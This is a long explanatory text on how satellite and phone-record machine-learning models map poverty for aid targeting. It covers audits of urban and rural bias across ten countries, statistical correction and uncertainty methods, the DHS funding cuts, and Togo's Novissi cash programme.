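| Whole country | 0.71 to 0.83 | 54 to 71% |
| Urban only | 0.51 to 0.74 | 46 to 65% |
| Rural only | 0.40 to 0.82 | 38 to 73% |

Paying regions at random would get 20 per cent right. In every country, the rank correlation within urban regions, rural regions or both was at least 0.09 lower than in the country as a whole. Urban regions were easier to rank than rural ones in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and harder in the other seven.

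The national figures look better largely because towns are richer than villages and look very different from above. Indonesia's map explains 58 per cent of the variation in wealth, but a list of which regions are urban and which are rural would explain 52 per cent, since that distinction has a correlation of 0.72 with wealth. In Peru the figures are 69 and 59 per cent. In the United States the map explains 49 per cent and such a list only 8 per cent, so American images must contain much more information about wealth than whether a place is built up.

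Maps inevitably lose some accuracy when they compare only urban areas or only rural ones, because wealth varies less among similar areas and errors of a given size change their ranking more. Some of the apparent error also comes from the surveys. Yeh and colleagues compared survey averages and satellite predictions with independent census data from eight countries, and the surveys matched the censuses only slightly better than the predictions did. A map may therefore rank neighbourhoods somewhat better than a test against noisy survey labels suggests. The national accuracy figure is still not a good guide for a programme limited to cities.

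### Which places gain and lose aid

Errors between town and country also changed how much aid each received in the simulated national programmes. The table gives the rural share of regions that would be paid under the survey and under the satellite map, and the rank correlation between being urban and being wealthy.

| Country | Correlation of urban status with wealth | Rural share, survey | Rural share, satellite map | Difference in points |
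|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.72 | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| India | 0.30 | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.72 | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| Kenya | 0.60 | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Mexico | 0.51 | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Peru | 0.77 | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Philippines | 0.53 | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |
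| United States | 0.28 | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |

Rural areas lost roughly 1 to 5 percentage points in eight countries and gained 2 to 3 in the Philippines and the United States. These shifts are small compared with the total error, since the national programmes picked 29 to 46 per cent of their regions wrongly. Many of those mistakes must have swapped one village for another, or cancelled out between town and country. In Peru, where each simulated programme paid about 57 clusters, the loss of 4.9 points amounts to about three clusters.

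The same shift can be large for towns because they start with so few places. Towns in Peru got almost three times the share they would have had under the survey, while towns in the Philippines lost about a third of theirs.

Aiken and colleagues attribute the pattern to two errors that push in opposite directions. One is reversion to the mean. In all ten countries, the maps overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth on average, as shrinkage would when towns are richer. Uniform shrinkage alone would not redirect any aid, but individual predictions also scatter. Suppose 95 per cent of the poorest fifth of regions are rural, but only 80 per cent of those just above the cut-off. If errors give three in ten of the poorest fifth's places to regions just above the cut-off, the rural share of the regions selected falls to 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5 per cent. In India and Honduras,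 where nearly all the poorest regions are rural, almost any error at the cut-off favours towns.

The other error is relying on built-up land as a sign of wealth. A model that does this will give a poor urban district a score close to that of its richer neighbours. The programme then misses the urban poor and gives their places to villages.

Aiken and colleagues suggest that this second error outweighs the first where urban status and wealth are only weakly related. The correlations in the table only partly support this. India's and Mexico's are both lower than the Philippines', yet using the maps took aid away from rural areas in both countries. Mexico and the Philippines are useful to compare because the survey puts about 90 per cent of the poorest fifth in rural areas in both. Their maps differ in how much they add to a guess about urban status. In the Philippines, an image-based prediction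 of whether a region is urban ranks regions by wealth nearly as well as the wealth map does (0.63 against 0.72). In Mexico, it does much worse than the map (0.57 against 0.83), so the Mexican map must draw on other signs of wealth.

A more direct test used the differences between the 100 random splits. In all ten countries, rural areas tended to lose more aid in the splits where predicted wealth was more compressed, but the relation was weak. Even in Kenya, where it was strongest, it accounted for only about 9 per cent of the differences between splits. The second error had clear support only in the United States, where rural areas gained more when predicted wealth followed predicted urban status more closely (a correlation of 0.47). The two errors are a reasonable explanation of the pattern, but these tests do not establish it for each country.

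### Nigeria's apparent contradiction

Nigeria seems to be an exception. Aiken and colleagues report that, on average, its map ranked rural areas as poorer than they were, which should have brought them more aid, but the simulated programme gave them 2.4 points less.

Both results can be true because the average rank error covers every rural region, while the programme depends only on who falls below the cut-off. In an invented example, ten regions are ordered from poorest to richest, with the rural ones in positions 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. A map moves the rural regions to positions 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Their average position falls from 4.4 to 4.0, so they look poorer overall. But an urban region now holds position 2, so a programme that pays the two poorest regions pays one rural region instead of two.

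Something similar probably happened in Nigeria, with better-off villages ranked too low and some of the poorest ranked too high. An audit that reported only the average rank error would have misidentified which group lost out.

### Comparing the maps with random error

Any inaccurate measure of wealth would misdirect some aid, so Aiken and colleagues checked whether satellite maps misdirect it differently from a measure with random errors. They added random noise to each region's surveyed wealth, with a variance equal to the map's mean squared error, and ranked the regions by the result. This ranking shows where aid would go under an equally inaccurate measure whose errors were unrelated to buildings, roads or anything else in the images.

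In the Philippines and the United States, the noised measure moved aid away from rural areas, while the satellite maps moved it towards them. The results in those two countries must therefore come from something specific to the images rather than from general inaccuracy.

This conclusion is stronger than it may look, because two measures with the same squared error can differ in how well they rank wealth. The Philippine map explains 47 per cent of the variation in wealth, leaving a squared error of 0.53 if wealth has a variance of 1. Adding noise of that size to true wealth gives a measure whose correlation with true wealth is 1/√1.53, or about 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the map. If only random scatter mattered, allocating aid by the map should have moved even more of it away from rural areas than allocating by the noised measure did.

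The comparison rules out much less for the other eight countries, because random error alone would have produced a bias in the same direction, and often a larger one. Aiken and colleagues suggest that reliance on built-up land may partly offset reversion to the mean in these countries. If so, making a model better at recognising urban poverty could divert more aid from villages unless its other errors also shrank.

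### Two repairs and the labels they need

Aiken and colleagues tried two simple corrections. One, mean recalibration, adds one constant to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that each group's average prediction matches its average surveyed wealth in the training data. This usually brought the urban-rural split of aid closer to the split based on the survey. In some countries it also made the map slightly more accurate overall, raising R² by up to 0.02.

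The maps overestimate rural wealth on average, so recalibration lowers rural predictions relative to urban ones and sends more aid to villages in every country. This helps in Peru, but villages in the Philippines and the United States were already getting too much aid. In those two countries, recalibration can worsen the split between rural and urban areas by pushing poor urban districts even further above the cut-off. In Mexico, it turned a small shortfall in rural aid into an excess.

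The alternative is to use separate selection thresholds for urban and rural regions. If 11 per cent of the poorest fifth of regions in the training survey are urban, as in Colombia, the programme reserves 11 per cent of its places for the urban regions with the lowest predicted wealth. The remaining places go to the rural regions with the lowest predicted wealth. This works whichever error dominates, and it brought the urban-rural split close to the survey's in all ten countries. Aiken and colleagues point out that their set-up more or less guarantees this result, because random splitting gives the training and test regions similar proportions of urban poor. Separate thresholds don't change the ranking within each group, so Philippine towns would get the right number of places, but the programme could still choose the wrong districts.

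Both repairs require knowing whether each region is urban or rural, including where no survey took place. When Aiken and colleagues replaced the true labels with predictions from the same images, neither repair helped much. The images predict urban status well in most countries, but the wealth map already reflects that information. A poor urban district that looks like a village, or a village that looks like a town, is likely to cause errors in both the wealth and the urban-rural predictions.

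Better settlement maps might solve this. *A high resolution urban and rural settlement map of Africa* presents a map with 10-metre detail. It agrees with DHS urban and rural labels more closely than a widely used global product, which tends to classify too much land as urban. However, the new map also comes from satellite images, so its errors may overlap with those of a wealth map. DHS labels also follow each country's own definition of "urban", so no single rule can match them across the continent.

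### Weak images and missing surveys

Every region in the ten-country audit had survey labels, and Aiken and colleagues split the regions at random, which spread the training regions evenly across each country. They chose this design because it resembles the usual task of filling gaps in a country that already has a survey. The audit therefore measures how much images miss even when labels are available throughout a country. The researchers never varied how many surveys each place had, so the audit cannot show what happens when interviewers skip a place.

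Two other studies offer some evidence on how well such maps work where survey data are missing. Smythe and Blumenstock compared Nigeria's map with a separate survey of 22,110 households. The correlation was slightly lower in wards the DHS had not visited (0.76) than in those it had (0.79). In Malawi, Zheng and colleagues found that their model did about as well with 144 labelled places, a tenth of the survey, as rival models did with all of it. In both cases, though, the gaps were scattered among surveyed places, which makes them easier to fill than a whole region where no one has done any interviews. The DHS had reached all of Nigeria's states, so even an unvisited ward had surveyed ones in the same state.

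Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, came closer to testing it in Sri Lanka. They trained a model on phone records and satellite data to rank 13,985 small divisions by an asset index from the 2012 census, leaving out one province at a time. The model identified 94 per cent of the poorest quarter of divisions in the Western Province, but only 46 per cent in the Northern Province, which went through a civil war. Wealth may be harder to predict in the Northern Province, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the missing labels without a score there from a model trained on some of that province's divisions.

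Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, studied predictions for unsurveyed areas in East Africa. Their models overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and tended to underestimate it in richer, urban ones. The average errors in the ten-country audit were in the same direction. Spatial methods improved accuracy overall, but barely improved it where the models had performed worst. Ru and colleagues call for more representative surveys and better satellite measures of poverty.

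The Sri Lankan study also ranked urban places less accurately than rural ones. Even with phone records included, its rank correlation was 0.52 among urban divisions, compared with 0.76 among rural ones. Satellite measurements alone identified 69 per cent of the 25 poorest districts, compared with 86 per cent when Algama and colleagues added phone records and features that a neural network had extracted from images. The 86 per cent figure may be too high, because they could not confirm that the network's training had excluded the test districts.

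Errors were about 11 per cent larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. This could matter for poor urban districts that border rich ones, although the group also includes rich divisions in poor surroundings. The link between error and contrast with neighbours was somewhat stronger for satellite data than for phone records, perhaps because landscape measurements change too gradually to capture sharp local differences. Algama and colleagues added each division's difference from its neighbours to the satellite inputs, but this had almost no effect.

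All 1,925 Sri Lankan divisions that the index classes as poor are rural, so an audit based on the index could not test whether the map misses the urban poor. Algama and colleagues caution that this does not mean Sri Lankan cities have no poverty. The index and official estimates of consumption poverty agree on only 17 of the 25 poorest districts. If a ministry used the index's labels to set separate thresholds for urban and rural areas, it would reserve no places for cities.

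## Correcting satellite wealth maps with existing surveys

An analyst who knows how strongly a satellite map compresses differences in wealth can rescale the map to correct for this, and old surveys may be enough to estimate the amount of compression. For most maps of Africa, those surveys come from the DHS, which is now producing fewer new ones.

### The surveys behind the maps

Early in 2025 the US government cancelled a contract worth about 237 million dollars to fund the DHS until 2029. According to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* to the UK Parliament (2026), the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already under way in 25 countries.

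The programme has continued on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF, which runs it, 39 million dollars, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added 4 million. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, counted 16 surveys under way in February 2026. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) counted 15 that May, and six new datasets in the previous six months. But ICF has paused its revision of the core questionnaire, and Abdel Ghany reports that training, technical support and methodological research have stopped. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and no funding is secured after that. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

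More than 470 past surveys remain free to use, according to The DHS Program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Analysts can use them to test and correct a map for the years and places they cover, but not to find out what has changed since. The shortage of new surveys matters most in countries with few other sources. PRB reports that the DHS supplied 16 per cent of the UN's data on under-five mortality worldwide, but 57 per cent in the least developed countries.

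### Stretching predictions by a constant factor

In their 2025 paper on debiasing, Pettersson and colleagues tested corrections on about 69,000 surveyed clusters in Africa, which they divided into five parts. They used three parts to train a neural network to predict wealth from satellite images. The fourth was a calibration set, labelled data kept out of training and used to measure and correct the model's errors. The fifth stood in for places without a survey. They then rotated the parts and repeated the process.

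The uncorrected model had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76. For every additional point of true wealth, its predictions rose by only 0.79 points on average.

The paper is mainly about evaluating aid projects. One team would publish a wealth map, and many others would use it to compare places that received a project with places that did not. If the map understates differences in wealth, these comparisons will also understate the project's effect.

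Linear calibration assumes that this compression is the same at all levels of wealth. Let y be a place's true wealth and ŷ its prediction:

ŷ = k y + m + e

Here e is an error that averages zero. The analyst fits this line to the calibration set to estimate k and m, then solves for y:

corrected prediction = (ŷ − m) / k

With k = 0.79 and an average wealth of 33, the average prediction for villages with a true wealth of 10 is 14.8, and the correction brings it back to 10. But the correction also divides e by 0.79, so the scatter around that average grows by 27 per cent.

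### Tweedie's correction and the sign of the score

Shrinkage may not be uniform. If most places in the training data have wealth near 15 or near 50, a model may pull its predictions towards whichever of those values is closer. Tweedie's correction is meant to account for this by using the whole distribution of predictions.

The original formula dates from 1956 and concerns noisy readings. If a reading z is a true value ω plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², then

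E[ω | z] = z + σ² × d/dz log p(z)

where p is the density of the readings, a curve that is high where readings are common. The derivative of log p is known as the score. It is positive below a peak and negative above it, so adding it moves each reading towards the nearest peak. This is sensible for a noisy reading, but a satellite prediction has already moved towards the common values, and adding the score would usually move it further.

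Pettersson and colleagues reverse the roles of truth and prediction. A well-trained model's predictions vary less than the truth, so they treat the truth as the prediction plus noise, y = ŷ + ε, where ε has variance σ² and is unrelated to ŷ. Tweedie's formula now gives the average prediction among places with the same true wealth:

E[ŷ | y] = y + σ² × d/dy log p_Y(y)

The score on the right depends on the distribution of true wealth, which is unknown in places without surveys. The paper proves that this score equals the average score of the predictions, s(ŷ), among places with true wealth y. Substituting it and rearranging gives

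y = E[ŷ − σ² s(ŷ) | y]

The corrected prediction is therefore ŷ − σ² s(ŷ). The minus sign moves predictions away from the peaks, which reverses the shrinkage.

A September 2025 version of the paper had a plus sign in its correction formula. It started from ŷ = k y + ε and derived [ŷ + σ² s(ŷ)] / k. The appendix proof is valid for that model, but the formula gives the best guess of a place's wealth given its prediction, which a well-trained model already supplies. Suppose wealth and predictions are normally distributed and R² is 0.75. The numerator multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.75, and dividing by k = 0.75 restores the original distance. Setting k to 1, as some textbook versions do, would shrink the predictions toward the mean a second time. The later formula, which has a minus sign and no k, multiplies the distance by 4/3, exactly as linear calibration would.

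The size of the correction depends on σ², which is hard to estimate. As training continues, a network starts to memorise the places it was trained on, and its errors become larger on new places than on the training data. The researchers found that estimating σ² from the calibration set led to overcorrection, so they recommend estimating it from the training data instead.

### Penalising errors among the rich and the poor

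Ratledge and colleagues (2022) change the training itself. They divide the labelled places into five equal groups by true wealth and calculate the average error in each, B₁ to B₅. The model then minimises

mean squared error + λ × (largest of B₁², …, B₅²)

If the model overestimates the poorest fifth by 6 points and underestimates the richest fifth by 8, with smaller errors in between, the penalty is 64λ. Pettersson and colleagues tried several values of λ and chose 15. This raised the slope from 0.79 to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

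That fall doesn't necessarily mean the penalised model ranks places worse. Stretching an ideal map with an R² of 0.75 until its slope is 1 doesn't change the ranking, but it lowers R² to 0.67 because it magnifies the errors. Applying the penalty requires retraining the model, so a ministry that has only the finished map can't use this method.

### Prediction-powered inference and fresh labels

Linear calibration, Tweedie's correction and the quintile penalty all reuse labels from the original surveys. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs new ones from the population under study. To estimate average wealth, it takes the average prediction among places without labels and subtracts the average error among newly surveyed places:

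estimate = average of f(x) in unlabelled places − average of [f(x) − y] in labelled places

Suppose a model predicts an average wealth of 40 for 900 unvisited villages. Interviewers visit another 100, chosen at random, and find that the model overestimates their wealth by 3 points on average. Subtracting that error gives a corrected estimate of 37 for the unvisited villages. The correction works even if the relation between images and wealth has changed since the model's training, because the new interviews measure the current error. With few interviews, however, the measured error is uncertain.

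### Tests on simulated and real places

Pettersson and colleagues first compared the methods on artificial data where they knew a programme's true effect. They generated each place's wealth, used a random neural network to turn it into 100 numbers that stood in for an image, and trained a second network to predict wealth from those numbers. They repeated this for 51 true effects between −2 and 2. The slope in the table is how much the estimated effect rises when the true effect rises by 1, so a slope of 1 means no compression.

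| Method | Slope (± standard error) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 ± 0.004 | 0.48 |
| Quintile penalty | 0.641 ± 0.024 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% fresh labels | 0.985 ± 0.028 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | 1.008 ± 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 ± 0.006 | 0.04 |

This test was easy for the corrections that reuse old labels, because the artificial programme could affect an image only by changing wealth. A real project might pave a road without making any household richer. The model could then predict more wealth because of the road, and stretching the map's predictions would enlarge that error. The proof that Tweedie's correction gives unbiased comparisons assumes that predictions for places with the same true wealth do not depend on which group a place belongs to. This assumption fails for a comparison of town and country when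 the map treats built-up land as a sign of wealth.

On real images, the researchers averaged wealth over regions roughly the size of a municipality or county. Tweedie's correction raised the slope between true and predicted averages from 0.83 to 0.90 and lowered the mean absolute error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 surveyed clusters, the slope reached 0.99. A region's correction averages the scores of its places, so it is noisier when the region has few places.

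The last test used projects funded by the World Bank and the Chinese government. For each funder and sector, such as Chinese health projects, the researchers compared villages in regions that had a project three to eight years earlier with villages elsewhere, once using surveyed wealth and once using predicted wealth. Comparing the two results shows whether the map leads to the same answer as the survey. The differences between villages do not reliably estimate what the projects achieved, because funders choose where to work.

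Across 29 such comparisons, the slope was 0.958 without correction and 0.998 with Tweedie's correction. (The paper calls these figures correlations, but they match its listed estimates only when computed as slopes.) Tweedie's correction also reduced the mean absolute error from 0.69 to 0.57 points. Prediction-powered inference had an error of 0.73 points with 10 per cent fresh labels, but did better than Tweedie's correction with more of them.

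This is weaker support for the correction than it may seem, because there was little to correct. If uniform shrinkage were the only problem, the uncorrected slope should have been about 0.79, as it was for single clusters. The images may also show what kind of region a village is in, which would partly preserve differences between regions. Tweedie's correction widened the differences by about 4 per cent. Dividing by 0.79 would have widened them by 27 per cent, which is too much. Tweedie's correction also made some comparisons worse. For Chinese industry, mining and construction projects, the difference was 21.3 points in the survey, 23.8 in the raw map and 24.2 in the corrected map.

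### When a correction changes who gets aid

A project evaluation compares averages, but an aid programme has to choose particular places. Let g be a correction that applies equally everywhere and always rises with the prediction. For any two places with predictions a and b,

g(a) < g(b) exactly when a < b

Like uniform shrinkage, such a correction therefore doesn't change how villages rank or which ones are in the poorest fifth. This is true of all linear calibration because k is positive.

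With a fixed cut-off L, the ministry pays a village if g(ŷ) < L. This is the same as ŷ < g⁻¹(L), which for linear calibration is ŷ < kL + m. So the ministry could pay the same villages by keeping the uncorrected map and moving the cut-off to g⁻¹(L).

Suppose 10,000 villages have normally distributed wealth with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and an ideal map has an R² of 0.75. A programme pays every village below 30, and 912 villages are truly that poor.

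| Map | Villages paid | Of these, in need | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 618 | 451 | 51% | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,241 | 676 | 26% | 46% |

The corrected map halves exclusion error but doubles the number of payments and counts far more villages as poor than there are. Paying every village with a raw prediction below 35 would pay exactly the same villages. Villages with a raw prediction of 30 have an average true wealth of 30, but the correction moves them to 23.3. The correction makes predictions right on average for villages with a given true wealth, but a ministry knows only the predictions. If leaving out a poor village is much worse than paying one that is slightly too rich, the corrected map may still be the better choice.

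Tweedie's correction can change the ranking of places if the predictions form two clusters. Suppose half of them lie around 20 and half around 60, with a standard deviation of 8 in each cluster, and σ is 10. The correction moves a prediction of 39 up to about 47, away from the lower peak, and a prediction of 41 down to about 33. The two places swap order although nothing in their data supports the swap. An analyst can check for this by plotting corrected predictions against raw ones and looking for stretches where the curve falls.

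Correction can also change how regions rank. A linear correction keeps regional averages in the same order because it changes an average the same way it changes a single place's value, but a curved correction may reorder them. Suppose one region has villages at 10 and 50 and another has two villages at 29. The first looks slightly richer on average, but a correction that turns 10, 29 and 50 into 2, 28 and 52 makes it look poorer. Even a linear correction can change how regions rank by the share of villages below a poverty line. For example, if every village in a region is at 22, it may move them all below a line of 20.

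Correcting each group separately can change how places rank. Suppose rural predictions average 25 with k = 0.6, and urban ones average 55 with k = 0.8. Separate linear calibration moves a village from 28 to 30 and an urban district from 30 to 23.8, so the district now looks poorer than the village. This method requires knowing which group each place is in, as does the urban and rural recalibration that Aiken and colleagues tried. It also requires enough labels in each group to estimate its k, and labels are likely to be scarce where interviewers rarely go.

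### How uncertain a single prediction is

None of these corrections tells a ministry how far to trust the prediction for a particular village. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, from August 2026, Pettersson and colleagues trained a network to predict percentiles of wealth as well as a single best estimate. For a percentile τ, written as a fraction, each training place adds an error of

τ (y − ŷ) if y is above ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if it is below

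At τ = 0.05, the loss function penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when the network predicts a value that only 5 per cent of comparable places fall below. The network's predicted 5th and 95th percentiles then form a 90 per cent interval.

In the researchers' tests on new places, these intervals contained the true wealth only 79.5 per cent of the time. Conformal calibration corrects this with a calibration set of neighbourhoods. For each one, the analyst calculates how far the true wealth lies outside its interval, using a negative number if it lies inside. With 999 neighbourhoods, the analyst takes the 900th smallest of these distances and widens every new interval by that amount at both ends.

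The method works because, if a new neighbourhood is like those in the calibration set, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the widened interval contains the neighbourhood's true wealth. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, though the intervals will then be very wide. After calibration, 90.0 per cent of the intervals contained the true value.

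Half of the calibrated intervals were wider than 28.7 points on the 100-point index. An interval of that width centred on average wealth runs from 18.1, where households have basic floors and few durable goods, to 46.8, where they have televisions and refrigerators. About 40 per cent of all surveyed neighbourhoods fall within that range.

Intervals this wide are almost unavoidable with an R² of 0.75. Wealth in these surveys has a standard deviation of about 19 points, and a model that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained has typical errors half that size. If the errors are normal, a 90 per cent interval is about 31 points wide. Halving that width would take an R² of about 0.94, far higher than in any of the eight recent studies the paper reviews.

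### Leaving some places undecided

A programme with a poverty line only needs to know which side of the line a neighbourhood is on, not its exact wealth. Pettersson and colleagues classify a neighbourhood as above or below the line if the whole interval for its wealth lies on that side, and otherwise call it indeterminate. They set the line at 20 and aimed to misclassify at most 5 per cent of the neighbourhoods on either side.

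| Method | Poor neighbourhoods placed above the line | Better-off neighbourhoods placed below it | Neighbourhoods classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Uncalibrated intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Standard conformal intervals are needlessly cautious here because they guard against errors in both directions. A poor neighbourhood can be wrongly placed above the line only if the lower end of its interval is too high. Conformalized thresholding, the researchers' own method, therefore calibrates each end separately, using calibration neighbourhoods truly below the line for the lower end and those above it for the upper end. This lets the programme classify twice as many neighbourhoods as standard intervals do while keeping both error rates at 5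 per cent, but about three in ten remain undecided.

A procedure called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control) uses interviewers to check neighbourhoods whose eligibility is uncertain. The ministry first decides what share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to exclude by mistake. Within that limit, SAFE screens out neighbourhoods confidently predicted to be above the eligibility line. It pays those confidently predicted to be below the line, and interviewers survey the rest. A second setting determines how confident the prediction must be for a neighbourhood to be paid without a survey. The computer tries 101 values from 0 to 1 for this setting and uses the calibration set to estimate which leaves the most money per eligible neighbourhood.

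The researchers simulated SAFE in 17 countries with DHS surveys completed after 2020. They made predictions for each country with a model trained only on other countries. They counted the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods as eligible and set the cost of a survey at 100 per neighbourhood. At every permitted exclusion rate from 0 to 30 per cent, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient on average than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using standard conformal intervals.

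The simulated budget favours SAFE over surveys, however, because surveying every neighbourhood once would use all of it and leave nothing to give away. Paying all neighbourhoods equally would give each 100, while paying only the eligible ones, if they were known without a survey, would give each 400. With a budget ten times as large, surveying everyone would leave 3,600 per eligible neighbourhood out of a possible 4,000, and SAFE could improve on that by at most 11 per cent. SAFE is therefore most useful when payments are small compared with the cost of finding out who should get them. The simulation also treats a follow-up survey as free of error, although a real one would interview only some of the households.

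### The limits of the guarantee

The limit on exclusion error holds only if the calibration places resemble those where the ministry uses the map. If the calibration data were collected before a drought or a war, the map's errors may have changed since. The same problem arises if labels are missing not at random, for instance because interviewers skipped the poorest places for reasons the images don't show.

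Even when the two sets of places match, the guarantee applies only to the average over all eligible neighbourhoods. Suppose 1,000 are eligible, 100 of them in remote rural areas, and the ministry accepts an exclusion error of 5 per cent. SAFE may then exclude 50 eligible neighbourhoods. If 40 of those are remote, the exclusion error in remote areas is 40 per cent, although the overall rate is still 5 per cent. The urban poor could be excluded in the same way. In the researchers' maps, SAFE tended to pay poorer rural areas directly, withhold aid from dense city centres and send interviewers to many smaller cities.

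Pettersson and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each group that matters to the programme, but leave this for future work. They also recommend budgeting for a small, recent calibration survey in each region and repeating it as conditions change. For a 5 per cent limit, their proof requires at least 20 eligible neighbourhoods in the calibration set. If a quarter of neighbourhoods are eligible, that means surveying about 80 per region, or 400 for five regions. In Togo, they got 621 clusters from the DHS surveys of 1998, 2013–14 and 2017 combined.

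## Phone records and cash aid in Togo and elsewhere

A satellite map gives everyone in a village much the same score. Phone records differ from person to person, so a programme that uses them can try to find the poorest people within a village. But it can score only people who use a phone, and they tend to be better off than those who don't. Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, who carried out the ten-country satellite audit with a third researcher, have also led much of the work on phone records, including studies in Togo, Afghanistan and Bangladesh.

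### From call records to a poverty score

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, used logs from both of Togo's phone companies. For each call, the logs list both phone numbers, the date and time, the duration and the cell tower that carried it. They have similar entries for text messages, mobile-money payments and, from 2020, internet use. The logs do not include what people said or wrote.

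Software condensed each subscriber's log into a row of 857 to 1,042 numbers, the x of the earlier sections. Many are simple counts and averages, such as the number of contacts or the share of calls made at night. Others describe movement. The radius of gyration, for example, is the typical distance between a person's calls and the average position of all their calls. Suppose someone makes three calls from their village and one from a market 20 kilometres away. The average position is 5 kilometres from the village, and the radius is

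√[(5² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / 4] = √75 ≈ 8.7 kilometres

The logs do not record who is poor, so the researchers needed labels. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people who probably lived in the areas the programme targeted. The calls lasted about 40 minutes, too short to measure consumption, which had taken about three hours in an earlier face-to-face survey. The researchers therefore used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption, in this case from twelve easily reported facts. In the face-to-face survey, the formula explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, so the labels were rough estimates.

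The last step was to fit a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Its predictions for people outside the training data had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test. Much of this came from knowing where people were, since a model that used only the location of calls reached 0.35. In the full model, eight of the ten most-used inputs were counts or shares of calls from a particular prefecture (one of Togo's 40 larger districts), according to the working-paper version, *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021).

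### How Novissi chose areas and people

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, soon after the first COVID-19 cases. People registered by phone and received about 10 dollars every two weeks as mobile money. In the first phase, the government paid some 510,000 people in and around the capital, Lomé, who were listed in the voter registry as having informal occupations. It then worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, to extend the programme to the countryside. The government had no list of poor households, and the last census, from 2011, did not include data on wealth.

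The rural phase first selected areas. The researchers averaged the satellite-based Relative Wealth Index over the population of each of Togo's 397 cantons, and the government made the 100 poorest by this measure eligible. The index's model was trained on surveys from neighbouring countries, and its canton averages had a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in Togo's own survey. That survey covered too few households per canton for a firm test, but errors at this stage must have been common. A destitute person in one of the other 297 cantons could not qualify.

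Within the 100 cantons, the programme used the phone model to select recipients, paying registered subscribers whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. It had enough money for about 29 per cent of those who registered.

### Exclusion errors under different rules

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with other ways of choosing the same share of people. For the rural programme, they used the phone survey and counted the 29 per cent with the lowest proxy means test scores as poor. They also simulated a national programme with the face-to-face survey, where they could define poverty by measured consumption instead. Exclusion and inclusion errors are equal because each method selects 29 per cent of people and 29 per cent are counted as poor.

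| Rule | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
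| Ten-question poverty scorecard | not tested | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the geographic options the government considered. These are relative reductions. When the error rate falls from 67 to 53 per cent, the drop is 14 points, or 21 per cent of 67. A fall from 52 to 50 per cent is 2 points, or 4 per cent of 52. The 4 per cent figure comes from the simulated national programme. In the rural programme that Togo ran, the reduction was 13 to 21 per cent.

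They also found that the phone model's exclusion errors were 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of methods that need a full social registry, a list of households with details of their circumstances, which Togo did not have. These percentages are also relative. The phone model's error rate was 50 per cent, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for the registry methods. The figure for the proxy means test is probably too low, because the researchers built and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas lose accuracy as they age.

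The rural results depend on how well the proxy means test identifies poor people in the countryside. A version built only on rural households explained 17 per cent of the variation in their consumption. A household's prefecture was also an important part of the main formula, so a phone model that uses call locations could score well partly by reproducing that formula. Switching to the rural version left most of the comparisons about the same, though the asset index did better. When the researchers instead predicted measured consumption for rural households in the face-to-face survey, the correlation between predicted and measured values was only 0.31.

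All these figures come from simulations based on surveys done before the rural payments. The pandemic prevented a later survey that could have shown who received money.

### The case for comparing with the real alternative

Aiken and colleagues present phone-based selection as a supplement to established methods, for crises and for places with poor data. A proxy means test would have missed fewer poor people, but on this view that matters little, because Togo could not have carried one out in time. The relevant comparison is with the geographic rules, which the phone model outperformed in both tests.

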